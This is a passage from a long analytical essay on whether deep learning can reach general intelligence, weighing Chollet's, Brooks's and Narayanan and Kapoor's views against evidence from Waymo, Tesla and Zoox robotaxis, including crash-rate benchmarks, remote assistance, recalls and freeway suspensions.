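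These estimates are less contradictory than they look, because only some interventions prevent a crash. Drivers also take over when the car is in the wrong lane or makes them nervous. Suppose they intervene every 100 miles, and people crash once every 500,000 miles, a figure the sceptic also mentioned. If one intervention in 1,000 prevents a crash, the system alone would crash every 100,000 miles, or 5 times as often as a person. If one in 250 does, it would crash 20 times as often, and if every intervention does, 5,000 times as often. Most of the disagreement is therefore about what share of interventions prevent a crash, and Tesla is best placed to know that.

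Defenders were counting on Tesla's next computer, AI5, which they expected to have about nine times the memory and to arrive around the end of 2026. Sceptics doubt that this will be enough, since performance usually grows more slowly than computing power. DriveGPT's results partly support the sceptics. Making the model about 20 times larger, from 8 million to 163 million parameters, reduced collisions in the paths it planned by only 18%. But DriveGPT had too little data, which is supposedly not a problem for Tesla, so a larger model might help Tesla more.

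The new computer would allow a fairly clean test of the memory explanation. If cars with it need far fewer serious interventions on the same roads, with similar training data, that explanation will look much stronger. If they are only slightly better, defenders will need another one.

### Hours of practice

The other common objection is that a method that needs so much practice can't be learning the way people do. California requires learners under 18 to complete 50 hours of supervised driving before their test. The data in Waymo's study came to 447,000 hours, almost 9,000 times as much. The teacher in the self-play study had even more practice. If each of its 25 billion steps covered a tenth of a second, it drove for about 79 years without a break, or 14,000 times as long as the California learner.

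Language models compare about as badly with people. Baniodeh and colleagues mention that Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 14 trillion tokens, or perhaps 10 trillion words. Someone who read 250 words a minute for 16 hours a day from birth to age 18 would read about 1.6 billion words. The models' training text was more than 6,000 times longer.

One reply is that a learner driver already has years of relevant experience. A 16-year-old has spent nearly 90,000 waking hours seeing, moving about and predicting what other people will do. If all of that counts as practice, the ratio drops from 9,000 to about 5. Evolution also gave people a brain that is good at these things.

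It is fair to count the teenager's 90,000 hours of earlier experience, but doing so doesn't remove the difference between the teenager and Waymo's model. Hardly any of those hours involved driving, so the teenager must be very good at applying old experience to a new task, which is the ability critics say machines lack. Waymo's model also had the advantage of not having to learn to see, because other software had already turned the street into a list of objects and roads.

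The ratio also overstates how much data a machine needs. Waymo used 447,000 hours because more data kept helping, and didn't try to find the smallest amount that would produce a competent driver. A model that has already learned a lot about the world might need less driving, just as a person needs less because of what they learned in childhood.

Perhaps the best reply is that a company has to train a model only once, while every new human driver has to start from scratch. If the company puts a copy in 10,000 cars, the 447,000 hours of practice come to about 45 hours per car, slightly less than the Californian learner needs. For a taxi company, or for anyone who defines AGI by the work it can do, the huge amount of practice is then mostly a question of cost.

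Sharing what a system learns across many copies doesn't help if AGI means learning unfamiliar things from little experience, as Chollet defines it. By that definition, a system that needs thousands of times more practice than a person is a long way from general intelligence. Larger models do seem to need less data, but the 63% saving in the NVIDIA study would only reduce the ratio of a system's practice to a person's from 9,000 to about 3,300.

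## The case that useful narrow automation is enough

A taxi passenger pays for the driving and has little reason to care how many hours of training the software needed. Chollet similarly argued in *AI is cognitive automation, not cognitive autonomy* (2022) that deep learning was very useful even though it wasn't leading to general intelligence.

Chollet divided AI into three kinds. Cognitive automation puts human skills and concepts into software, which then does tasks that people normally do. Programmers can write the rules by hand or fit a network to examples. Cognitive assistance uses the same technology to help a person think or make something, such as an image generator in a design program. Cognitive autonomy would be an artificial mind that sets its own goals and adapts to situations its makers did not anticipate. He put nearly all existing AI in the first group and called the third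 science fiction for the foreseeable future.

He wrote that automation can at best handle "known unknowns", while intelligence can also handle "unknown unknowns". For example, the designers of a driverless car know that pedestrians will step into the road, though not when, but they probably didn't plan for wet concrete.

He used driverless cars to show both the value and the cost of automation. He estimated that companies had spent about $100 billion on them in ten years, roughly half the cost of the Apollo programme after inflation. The result was a few services that could handle a controlled subset of driving, which he credited more to years of engineering and hand-written code than to scale. He still called driverless cars a transformational change, and he expected automation to reach every industry, with returns in proportion to the work people put in. On this view, slow progress on driverless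 cars is normal and no reason to give up on them.

### Buying skill

Chollet's definition of intelligence explains why he could admire these systems without calling them intelligent. Written as a ratio, the definition from *Deep Learning with Python* is:

intelligence = range of new situations handled ÷ (experience + built-in knowledge)

Here are two driving systems with the same built-in knowledge and invented results:

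| | Practice | New situations handled | Situations per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 1,000 hours | 100 | 100 |
| System B | 10,000 hours | 100 | 10 |
| System B after more practice | 100,000 hours | 500 | 5 |

System B becomes the better driver, but its ratio has halved. Chollet says that engineers can "buy" skill in this way when the task is fixed, as it is in chess. In the 1970s the AI pioneer Allen Newell proposed chess as a goal for the field, because playing it seemed to require reasoning, memory and study. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, but researchers learned little about human intelligence from it, and it could have played only similar board games.

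Most passengers would still choose System B. But a system can meet a fixed target without being useful, let alone intelligent. Chollet also describes a 2009 contest in which Netflix offered $1 million for the most accurate film recommendations. The company never used the winning system because it was too complicated and needed too much computing power.

### How Chollet's view changed

Chollet has since become less sure that deep learning will remain mere automation. In late 2024 he saw OpenAI's o3 as showing the first signs of "genuine fluid intelligence", the ability to reason about something unfamiliar. He thought the important change was that such models search for a solution or adjust themselves while working on a problem, instead of only retrieving what they learned in training. He was still cautious, and wrote in a January 2025 post that the software developer Simon Willison quotes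 that passing his first test "says rather little about how intelligent your system is".

In March 2026 he released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games that a model has to work out without instructions. He told Fast Company Middle East, in *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models*, that models had more knowledge than a person but were bad at recombining it to understand something new. The best models scored below 1% at the time. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported his view that rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI.

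The improvement came within six months. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet co-founded, reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of levels when it could keep its earlier reasoning. According to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), Chollet said progress was twice as fast as he had expected and brought forward his forecast for AGI.

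ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI, because the games have fixed rules and goals and are much simpler than the real world. This is consistent with what Chollet said in March, that the games needed the ingredients of human intelligence only on a very small scale, with minutes of learning compared to a person's decades. The action count also leaves out everything the model learned in training, which belongs in the denominator of his ratio.

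In his 2022 essay, he argued that automation is valuable and that better automation will not turn into intelligence. The second claim now looks much less certain, but the first doesn't depend on it.

### Keeping language models boxed in

Brooks also expects language models to be useful if people confine them. In March 2025 he predicted that over the following decade successful ones would have "lots of mechanism" around them to keep them boxed in, and he said nobody had yet invented that mechanism for most applications. He argued, and repeated in January 2026, that a model trained to predict likely words produces something that sounds like an answer, whether or not it is true. When he asked ChatGPT how to adapt a compiler to Apple's new chips, it recommended plausible library functions that did not exist. Lawyers have submitted briefs citing precedents that language models invented in the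 same way.

For a legal assistant, part of the box could be simple. A program could check every citation in a draft against a database of cases and block the draft if a case is missing. This would catch an invented case but not a real one that fails to support the argument, so a lawyer would still have to read the cases. Brooks's own examples are the linked citations in Google's Gemini, which let users check an answer, and coding assistants, which he thinks have made real progress in a narrow field.

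Brooks adds that more training doesn't necessarily make models better, but boxing them in does. This gives training too little credit. Pixel Magazine reports that Astra's hallucination rate on the AA-Omniscience test was 51%, compared with 92% for OpenAI's previous model. When a model fails to give the right answer, the rate measures how often it gives a wrong one instead of admitting that it doesn't know. Training seems to have helped a lot, but Astra still gave a wrong answer in about half of those cases, so it needs to be boxed in as well.

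### Where mistakes are expensive

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, even if the underlying methods improve quickly. Companies have to turn a method into a product, and then people and organisations have to change how they work. One obstacle is what Narayanan and Kapoor call the "capability-reliability gap", the difference between what a system can do and what it can do dependably.

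This gap matters more in jobs where mistakes cost more. Suppose that automating a task saves £2 each time and a mistake costs £100. Automation pays if the software makes fewer than one extra mistake in 50 tasks. If a mistake costs £1 million, the limit is one in 500,000, which is four more nines in Karpathy's terms, though the task itself may be no harder.

Learning is also slower when mistakes have serious consequences. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Narayanan and Kapoor say that driving software improved through a similar loop, in which better software could drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data. But that loop took over two decades, because safety limited how much companies could expand their driving at each step. Self-play in a simulator can speed this up, at least for ordinary traffic.

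The evidence on adoption in "AI as Normal Technology" varies in strength. The paper cites its authors' review of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, such as predicting criminal risk, which found that most relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. It also cites a survey in which 40% of US adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. That survey is now old, and AI companies' revenue has since grown faster than most forecasters expected. Still, trying a product is different from reorganising work around it. Electric power took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity statistics, largely because factory owners first had to redesign their factories.

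### Widening a domain step by step

An engineer who accepts that a model will fail in unfamiliar situations can still build a useful product:

1. Choose a domain small enough to test.
2. Measure how often the system fails there, in conditions like those of real use.
3. Add a safe fallback for when the system is unsure, such as asking a person.
4. Widen the domain once failures are rare enough, and measure again.

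Suppose a company receives 1,000 customer enquiries. Its software gets 1% of the 900 ordinary ones wrong and 30% of the 100 unusual ones. If it answers them all, it makes 39 mistakes. If it passes the unusual ones to staff, who get 5% of them wrong, the total falls to 14, and staff handle only a tenth of the enquiries. If it recognises only 80 of the unusual ones and answers the other 20 itself, the total is 19. The software therefore doesn't have to solve unusual problems as long as it recognises most of them.

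The second step is easy to get wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a sepsis-prediction tool from the medical software company Epic that seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly relying on diagnoses doctors had already made.

Waymo limits its robotaxis to mapped areas. The cars are meant to treat a junction with a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a person. In a statement that Brooks quotes, Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on 20 December 2025, the day of a power cut in San Francisco, but that a spike in requests created a backlog. Waymo eventually paused the service and directed the cars to pull over.

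A hypothetical example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once every five hours, and each request takes one employee 30 seconds. Five employees can handle 600 requests an hour, and normally only 200 come in. If a power cut makes every moving car ask once an hour, requests rise to 1,000 an hour. After half an hour, about 160 cars are stopped waiting for help, and a car that joins the queue waits about 16 minutes.

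The service area hadn't changed, but the fleet had grown too large for its fallback. Waymo said it had set the confirmation rule early on and was now adapting it to its current scale. It planned to give the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. Brooks sees this as removing a safety feature because there weren't enough people to support it. Whether that is fair depends on how many of the 7,000 crossings the cars made without help.

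Brooks also points out that Waymo pays gig workers around $20 for small jobs such as closing a door a passenger left open. A driver would do this at no extra cost, so narrow automation has to save enough money to pay people to do what it can't.

Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed "Sydney", behaved bizarrely in long conversations in early 2023. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that its developers hadn't expected conversations to last more than a handful of turns. Microsoft responded by limiting conversations to five turns, then raised the limit in stages. This was the same method of restricting the domain, but Microsoft applied it only after the product had failed.

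Both cases support critics who say that bounded systems drift beyond their bounds. A larger fleet or a talkative user can take a system into conditions that nobody tested, even if the company never decides to widen the domain. Some bounds are also much easier to enforce than others. Software can check a car's position or count the turns in a conversation. Keeping a chatbot to certain subjects is harder because the software has to judge what each question is about, often using another trained network that can make its own mistakes.

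### Whether the money goes to a dead end

People who want general intelligence complain instead that useful products draw money and researchers away from better ideas. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, repeats Chollet's 2024 remark, made before the o3 results, that OpenAI "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years". OpenAI's models later did well on his own tests, which makes it less likely that their approach is a complete dead end, although another approach might have succeeded sooner.

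Revenue from useful products can also fund the search for alternatives. Brooks notes that training costs billions of dollars and that the largest models are too big for phones and robots, so anyone who finds a cheaper kind of network could make a fortune. He expects many candidates by 2036 but no clear winner. A company that wants a taxi service or a coding assistant isn't trying to build AGI, so the objection that deep learning can't reach it has little force for that company.

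### Whether "narrow" still fits

Advocates of scaling can object that "narrow" is out of date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* presents one model as the leader in computer use, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) quotes NVIDIA's Jensen Huang as saying that "AGI has arrived" and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying "I do think we're there", though neither man defined the term.

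One reply, from Chollet's textbook, is that no collection of task-specific skills adds up to general intelligence. That was more convincing when developers had to build each skill separately. A model that can learn an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than most people has more than a collection of skills. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) accepts that the model seems to be a genuine advance, but expects "loads of problems" with open-ended tasks in the real world and better results where answers can be checked.

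Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends less on models being narrow. They describe a "ladder of generality" on which each step makes it easier to get a computer to do something new, and they agree that language models have made a translation app almost trivial to build. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts their points about reliability and slow adoption, but objects that they use these points to play down AI's impact. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* points out that Narayanan has described a future in which chief executives could leave most big decisions to AI, which does not sound normal. The criticism of the name is fair, but even a very general model can have a narrow job, with limits on what it may do and checks on its work.

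General models are also harder to evaluate, because nobody can test every use of a model that does thousands of things. Pixel Magazine reports that Astra was far better than its predecessor at unfamiliar games but slightly worse at banking support. A bank that upgraded because of the headline scores could give its customers worse answers, so it would need to measure failures on its own enquiries again.

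## How far driverless cars have come

Robotaxis leave an unusually good record of how well a deep-learning product works in use, because US companies have to report their crashes to the road-safety regulator. But people who say that deep learning has or hasn't solved driving often mean different things by it. Most of them have one of these tests in mind:

1. **No driver in the car.** Members of the public can take a ride with no employee in the vehicle.
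2. **Fewer injuries than human drivers.** The cars have fewer injury crashes per mile than people do in the same places, by more than chance could explain.
3. **Little remote assistance.** The cars rarely need help from staff elsewhere, and still cope when there aren't enough staff to go round.
4. **Driving anywhere a person can.** This is roughly SAE's Level 5.

Waymo is the easiest company to test, because it publishes the number of miles its cars drive without anyone at the wheel.

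### Rides with nobody at the wheel

Waymo's driverless service has expanded faster than the company planned. It operated in five cities at the end of 2025, and Waymo planned to reach ten in 2026. Compton (2026) reported in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* that the service reached 14 cities in September, when Denver, San Diego and Tampa opened to the public.

Waymo opens a city in stages. Its cars first drive there with a specialist behind the wheel, then without one but only for employees, then for people on a waiting list, and finally for anyone with the app. Houston's waiting-list service began in February 2026, and Waymo opened it to everyone in August. San Diego and Tampa went faster. The cars there still carried specialists in early July, and by 14 October, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026), anyone could hail a car.

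This pace supports Patel's suggestion that taking a working robotaxi to a new city is much easier than building the first one. It doesn't show how much the cars had to learn in each city, because Waymo also maps and tests before opening service there.

California publishes the most detailed figures. Hubbard (2026) found in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day. That was its busiest month in the state, with 50% more rides than a year earlier. But a weaker summer left the third quarter with 3% fewer rides than the second.

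The cars drove 33.3 million miles in California that quarter and carried no passenger for 47.9% of them, up from 41.1% in the second quarter. The average ride took about 8.2 miles of driving, with the passenger on board for 4.25. Hubbard suggests that Waymo may have added cars faster than customers, moved cars around to prepare new areas, or spread them inefficiently while its freeway service was only partly back. These explanations have little to do with how well the cars drive, but the empty miles cost money and also matter for the injury figures.

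### Injury rates

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers on its safety page, regardless of who was at fault:

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
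| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo, or in the human driver's car | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

These are large differences, so the important question is whether the human benchmark is fair. Waymo's researchers build it as follows.

1. They take police records of crashes involving passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaving out freeways.
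2. They count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had a crash after 100. A robotaxi company counts its own cars, so the second figure is the right comparison.
3. For the any-injury rate, they allow for crashes that nobody reported to the police. The regulator estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so they divide the police figure by 0.68.
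4. They give more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. Suppose that people have 6 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown. Their average is 3. If Waymo does half its driving downtown, the fair benchmark is 4.

The third and fourth steps both tend to make Waymo look better, though there are good reasons for them. Without the third, the any-injury benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% below it. The fourth probably matters most in San Francisco, where the benchmark is 6.71, compared with 2.49 in Los Angeles. Waymo's rates in the two cities are fairly similar, at 0.67 and 0.86, so the gap between its 90% reduction in San Francisco and its 65% reduction in Los Angeles mostly reflects different estimates of how often human drivers crash. With the Los Angeles benchmark, the San Francisco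 reduction would be 73%. Across all five cities, the benchmark would have to be more than five times too high for Waymo's advantage to disappear.

The serious-injury figure is less certain because it is based on about 3 Waymo crashes, against 58 for the benchmark. Waymo needs a police report to put a crash in this category, and marks it "unknown" if it can't get one in time. Three more serious-injury crashes would lower the reduction from 95% to 90%, so a few missing reports wouldn't change the conclusion much.

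### Outside checks

Waymo employees did most of the research behind these figures, so suspicion is reasonable. Their methods have been peer-reviewed, most recently in a 2025 journal article covering 56.7 million miles. Anyone can check the crash counts against the regulator's public database, but the mileage is harder to check because federal rules don't require companies to report it.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, published its own comparison in July 2026. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers read the companies' crash reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They left out, for example, a car scraping its underside as it entered a car park. Waymo had 64 such reportable crashes, or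 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06. Its injury crash rate was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure.

The result was much weaker in San Francisco, where Waymo had 35% fewer crashes, and in Austin it had 4% more, though the Austin sample was small. The San Francisco result is compatible with Waymo's 90% figure, because it counts all crashes worth reporting, while the 90% figure counts only those with injuries. Together, they suggest that Waymo's cars are much better at avoiding serious crashes in San Francisco than minor ones.

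Insurance claims also suggest that driverless cars are safer than human drivers. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers in general. The reductions were 86% and 90% when compared with drivers of the newest cars, which have features such as automatic braking, so better equipment can't explain much of the difference.

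A third method doesn't use mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the kinds of crash that driverless cars and people have. This can show whether the kinds Waymo says it has nearly eliminated, crashes at intersections and crashes involving only one vehicle, are also a smaller share of the crashes that remain. It can't show who crashes more often. The paper concludes that the two approaches agree.

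Waymo has improved on human drivers least in rear-end crashes. It had 88 that caused injuries, against a benchmark of 169, whereas it had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against a benchmark of 404. Rear-end crashes now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, and most of them are probably other drivers hitting the robotaxi. Smart Cities Dive reports that, in the IIHS study, Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40% less often. The second figure is evidence against some people's worry that cautious robotaxis cause rear-end crashes by braking unexpectedly.

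### Objections to the comparison

凤凰网's *IIHS权威认证！Waymo自动驾驶事故率比人类低68%* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Electrek's coverage, lists several limits of the IIHS study, some of which weaken its findings much more than others.

- **Empty cars.** Nearly half of Waymo's miles have no passenger, so there are fewer people to injure. This must explain part of the reduction in injuries. But an empty seat doesn't protect anyone outside the car, and Waymo's safety page shows 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 86% fewer with cyclists.
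- **Slow streets.** Half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with limits below 25 mph, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Crashes at low speed injure fewer people. Comparing the same parts of a city removes some of this difference, but probably not all of it, because a taxi can choose quieter streets within a neighbourhood.
- **Darkness.** A larger share of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark. That may only mean that people take more taxis at night.

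Waymo acknowledges that its benchmark doesn't account for the time of day, because the figures for human mileage are annual averages. People crash more late at night, so if robotaxis do a larger share of their driving then than people do, the comparison is slightly unfair to Waymo.

The benchmark also includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. It is the right comparison for estimating the effect of replacing ordinary traffic with robotaxis, but a sober and attentive driver would be harder to beat. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Its claim to be safer than people is therefore about the average, and doesn't show that its robotaxis are safer than a careful driver.

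With those limits, Waymo passes the second test for injuries on city streets.

### Why deaths take longer

Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that Waymo's record comes entirely from mapped urban roads, and that catastrophic crashes are harder to judge. This difficulty arises mainly because human drivers rarely have fatal crashes, so even a very safe car must travel an enormous number of miles to show that it has fewer.

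Suppose people would have an average of three crashes of some kind over a certain distance. A car that was exactly as safe as they are would still have a 5% chance of having none, because e⁻³ is about 0.05. So a car has to complete roughly that distance without any such crash before anyone can be 95% confident that it is safer. Dividing three by the human rate gives the distance:

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed with no such crash |
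|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Death | about 0.012 | 250 million |

The last rate is close to the US average of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. That average is only a rough guide because it covers every kind of road and counts deaths instead of crashed vehicles. The distances also assume no fatal crashes. A single one, even one caused by a speeding driver hitting a stopped robotaxi, would raise the required distance from 250 million miles to about 400 million.

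Waymo's 271.3 million miles are therefore plenty to judge injury rates but barely enough to begin judging death rates. At the average US rate, human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over that distance. Waymo counts deaths and serious injuries together, which is sensible for now. A large fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, because the same kinds of crash cause both. But the cars could still have a rare, deadly fault that hasn't shown up yet.

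Waymo calculated that once the human benchmark covers more than 100 million miles, adding billions more makes almost no difference to the margin of error. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the smaller driverless fleet.

### How often the cars need help

Waymo's record on the third test is mixed. According to Hubbard, its cars in California made 161,824 stops in which remote staff helped them in the third quarter of 2026, or one every 206 miles.

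A person who drove 12,000 miles a year and needed help that often would call someone about once every six days, which would be worrying. But a company can provide this help cheaply. The stops come to about 1,760 a day across California, and if each took a minute, one or two employees would be busy at any given moment, on average.

In January 2026, Brooks wrote that robotaxi companies don't say how often people step in, but that it "is believed to be every few miles". The California figure is dozens of times lower, but it may not cover everything he had in mind, because it counts only stops, and staff might also answer a question while the car is moving.

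The rate was the same in the second and third quarters. Waymo may still be gaining what Karpathy calls "nines" of reliability, but this measure doesn't show it. Two quarters are too few to establish a trend, especially since the cars returned to freeways in the third.

### Brooks's objection

Brooks thinks this help disqualifies the cars as self-driving. He argues that when companies promised driverless taxis, they meant cars that would need no control from anyone. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he counts three groups of people behind Waymo's service: customer-support agents, remote staff who can tell a car to ignore a dark traffic light or turn left instead of right, and the gig workers who close doors. He calls the service a "watered down" version of what the industry had promised. He adds that his own company's warehouse robots have no remote operators.

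Waymo says its staff answer questions while the car does the driving. The SAE standard supports this. It defines remote assistance as information or advice that helps a driverless car continue its trip, and it classifies remote driving, in which a distant person steers and brakes, separately. So Brooks is wrong that cars with remote help fall short of Level 4, and the IIHS also puts Waymo at that level. But Brooks is right that most people didn't understand "self-driving" this way ten years ago, and that companies benefited from the misunderstanding.

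Brooks's best evidence is an incident outside his house, on a steep, narrow street in San Francisco, in November 2025. He was taking a delivery from a lorry parked facing uphill, and its driver was unloading a nine-foot pallet that stuck out past the side. An empty Waymo came down the hill and tried to squeeze through. Brooks walked at it until it backed away, but it tried twice more. He thinks it never detected the driver. After a long wait it turned round and left, presumably because a remote employee had told it to.

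A person would have understood that the lorry would be there for a while and found another route. The Waymo seems to have detected the gap without understanding the situation, which is much the same failing that Marcus and Cummings criticise. The statistics would have recorded the incident as one remote-assistance stop, if at all. This is only one case, and Waymo hasn't given its side, but it shows why the figure of one stop every 206 miles doesn't fully measure how well a car copes by itself.

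### The power cut

Remote help failed most visibly during the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025, when the cars' requests to staff created a backlog. The power cut started in the late morning and had spread across large parts of the city by nightfall. Waiting robotaxis blocked busy intersections, and more arrived behind them.

Waymo's cars got through more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, which counts in the company's favour. Brooks guesses that it had about 1,000 cars on the road, which would be about seven crossings each. But Waymo didn't say how many crossings needed a person's approval or how many cars got stuck, so nobody outside the company can work out a failure rate.

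Average demand for help is a poor guide to this kind of failure, and the events that cause a spike in requests may also cut the phone network or keep staff at home. Brooks asks what will happen in the next big earthquake. Part of Waymo's response to the power cut was to expand its training for police and firefighters, more than 25,000 of whom it had already trained. Brooks objects that they will have enough to do in a disaster without moving robotaxis.

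According to Brooks, Waymo's cars caused hours-long traffic jams across the north of San Francisco on 4 July 2026, as crowds gathered for fireworks near the Golden Gate Bridge. Waymo therefore passes the third test on an ordinary day, but it failed when many cars needed help at once, even though the date of the event was predictable.

### Freeways

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025 and stopped them six months later. One passenger said that his car drove through cones, swerved around large trucks and drove away from the police, and that he "felt utterly helpless" (SFist, 2026). According to SFist, he also posted a video showing that a remote operator had taken over the car before any of this began. If so, the operator who was supposed to help may have contributed to the problem.

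In May, Waymo suspended freeway rides in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami, the only areas that had them. The Miami Herald's *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* reports that the company was updating its software to handle construction zones and flooded roads better. Waymo had also recently paused all service in Atlanta, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*.

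A formal recall followed on 2 July. Because Waymo owns all its cars, a recall is mostly a software update and a public admission. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) explains that a car might enter a freeway construction zone and keep driving at speed, either because it didn't recognise the zone or because it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The second cause resembles that of Cruise's bus crash, where the software also gave a sensible aim too much weight in the wrong situation.

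Waymo resumed freeway service in Phoenix on 29 July, with other cities to follow, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). Hubbard found that access in California returned gradually over the summer. Waymo told reporters that the cars would again drive through construction areas, so it is claiming to have fixed the fault rather than just avoiding those areas.

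Waymo pointed out during the suspension that its cars get through more than 10,000 construction zones a day. That is a good record if failures are very rare, but at that volume, even one serious failure per 100,000 zones would mean one about every ten days. Most of those zones are presumably on slower streets, where driving through cones is less likely to kill anyone.

This episode should count against Waymo's safety record more than it does in the published figures. The human benchmark leaves out freeways, so the comparison of injury rates doesn't measure how the cars perform there.

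### Other recalls and investigations

Waymo also recalled its software in December 2025 because cars had driven past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off.

In January 2026 one of Waymo's cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, and NHTSA opened an investigation. According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the child came out from behind a tall SUV, and the car detected the child at once and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. Waymo says the child then stood up and walked to the pavement. In the company's computer model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

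A car's kinetic energy depends on the square of its speed, so if both speeds are right, the robotaxi hit the child with less than a fifth of the energy that the modelled driver's car would have. That is impressive braking, but a careful driver might have been going slower than 17 mph past a school with parked cars along the road. The model can't account for that because it starts from the robotaxi's own speed.

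### Everywhere else

No company passes the fourth test. The IIHS says Level 5 cars don't exist yet, and Brooks notes that nobody claims to have one.

Waymo serves only parts of fourteen cities, which are a small share of the places where Americans drive. It has expanded faster in 2026 than Brooks expected, but it would have to more than triple its number of cities in 2027 to disprove his prediction about 50 cities.

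Waymo is also expanding within cities. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) describes additions in October to Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo also plans to open in London, Munich and Singapore. People drive on the left in London and Singapore, which should be a good test of how well Waymo's models transfer.

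Snow is probably a better test. The five cities in Waymo's safety figures get very little of it, so neither the cars' record nor the human benchmark covers driving on snow. Denver gets a lot, and this is Waymo's first winter carrying the public there. If Waymo suspends the service whenever it snows, the expansion to Denver won't add much to what its cars can do.

Nobody has yet shown a car that can drive anywhere a person can, so the claim that driving is solved in this sense is a prediction. However, a limited service area doesn't prove that the technology can't work elsewhere.

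### Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese services

Waymo's competitors are harder to judge, mainly because they publish less. The IIHS couldn't calculate crash rates for the other US companies in its study because they hadn't provided their driverless mileage.

| Company | No driver in the car | Fewer injuries than people | Little remote assistance | Anywhere a person can drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Yes | Yes on city streets; too early to tell for deaths | Usually, but not when many cars need help at once | No |
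| Tesla | On a very small scale | Too few miles to tell | No comparable figures | No |
| Zoox | Yes, in small areas | No mileage to compare | No comparable figures | No |
| Apollo Go (Baidu) | Yes | No comparable study | No comparable figures | No |

Tesla started its taxi service in Austin in 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat of every car. Brooks reports that the service had about 30 cars and at least seven accidents by October. That month, Musk said the fleet would grow to 500 by the end of the year, and in November he said it would double.

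In mid-2026 Brooks still wrote that every Tesla taxi had a person in the front or in a car following behind. 凤凰网 reports that the taxis had driven about 380,000 driverless miles by late July. Both could be true if people in other cars followed the taxis on those miles. Waymo had driven about 700 times as far. Average human drivers would have had only one or two injury crashes over 380,000 miles, so even a record with no crashes would prove very little about the taxis' safety.

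Tesla's service area makes it look closer to Waymo than it is. After an expansion in October, its Houston zone alone covered about 250 square miles, about as much as Waymo added across five areas that week. But a company can offer service across a large zone with only a few cars. Tesla's progress matters a great deal to the argument over scale, but its taxi service doesn't yet provide enough evidence to settle it.

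Zoox, which Amazon owns, has gone further in one respect, building cars with no steering wheel or pedals, so nobody inside could take over. It carries passengers in parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco. At the start of 2026, the rides were free and only for people who had applied. In mid-2026, Brooks wrote that the San Francisco service had grown but was still not really open to the public. He puts Zoox about two years behind Waymo.

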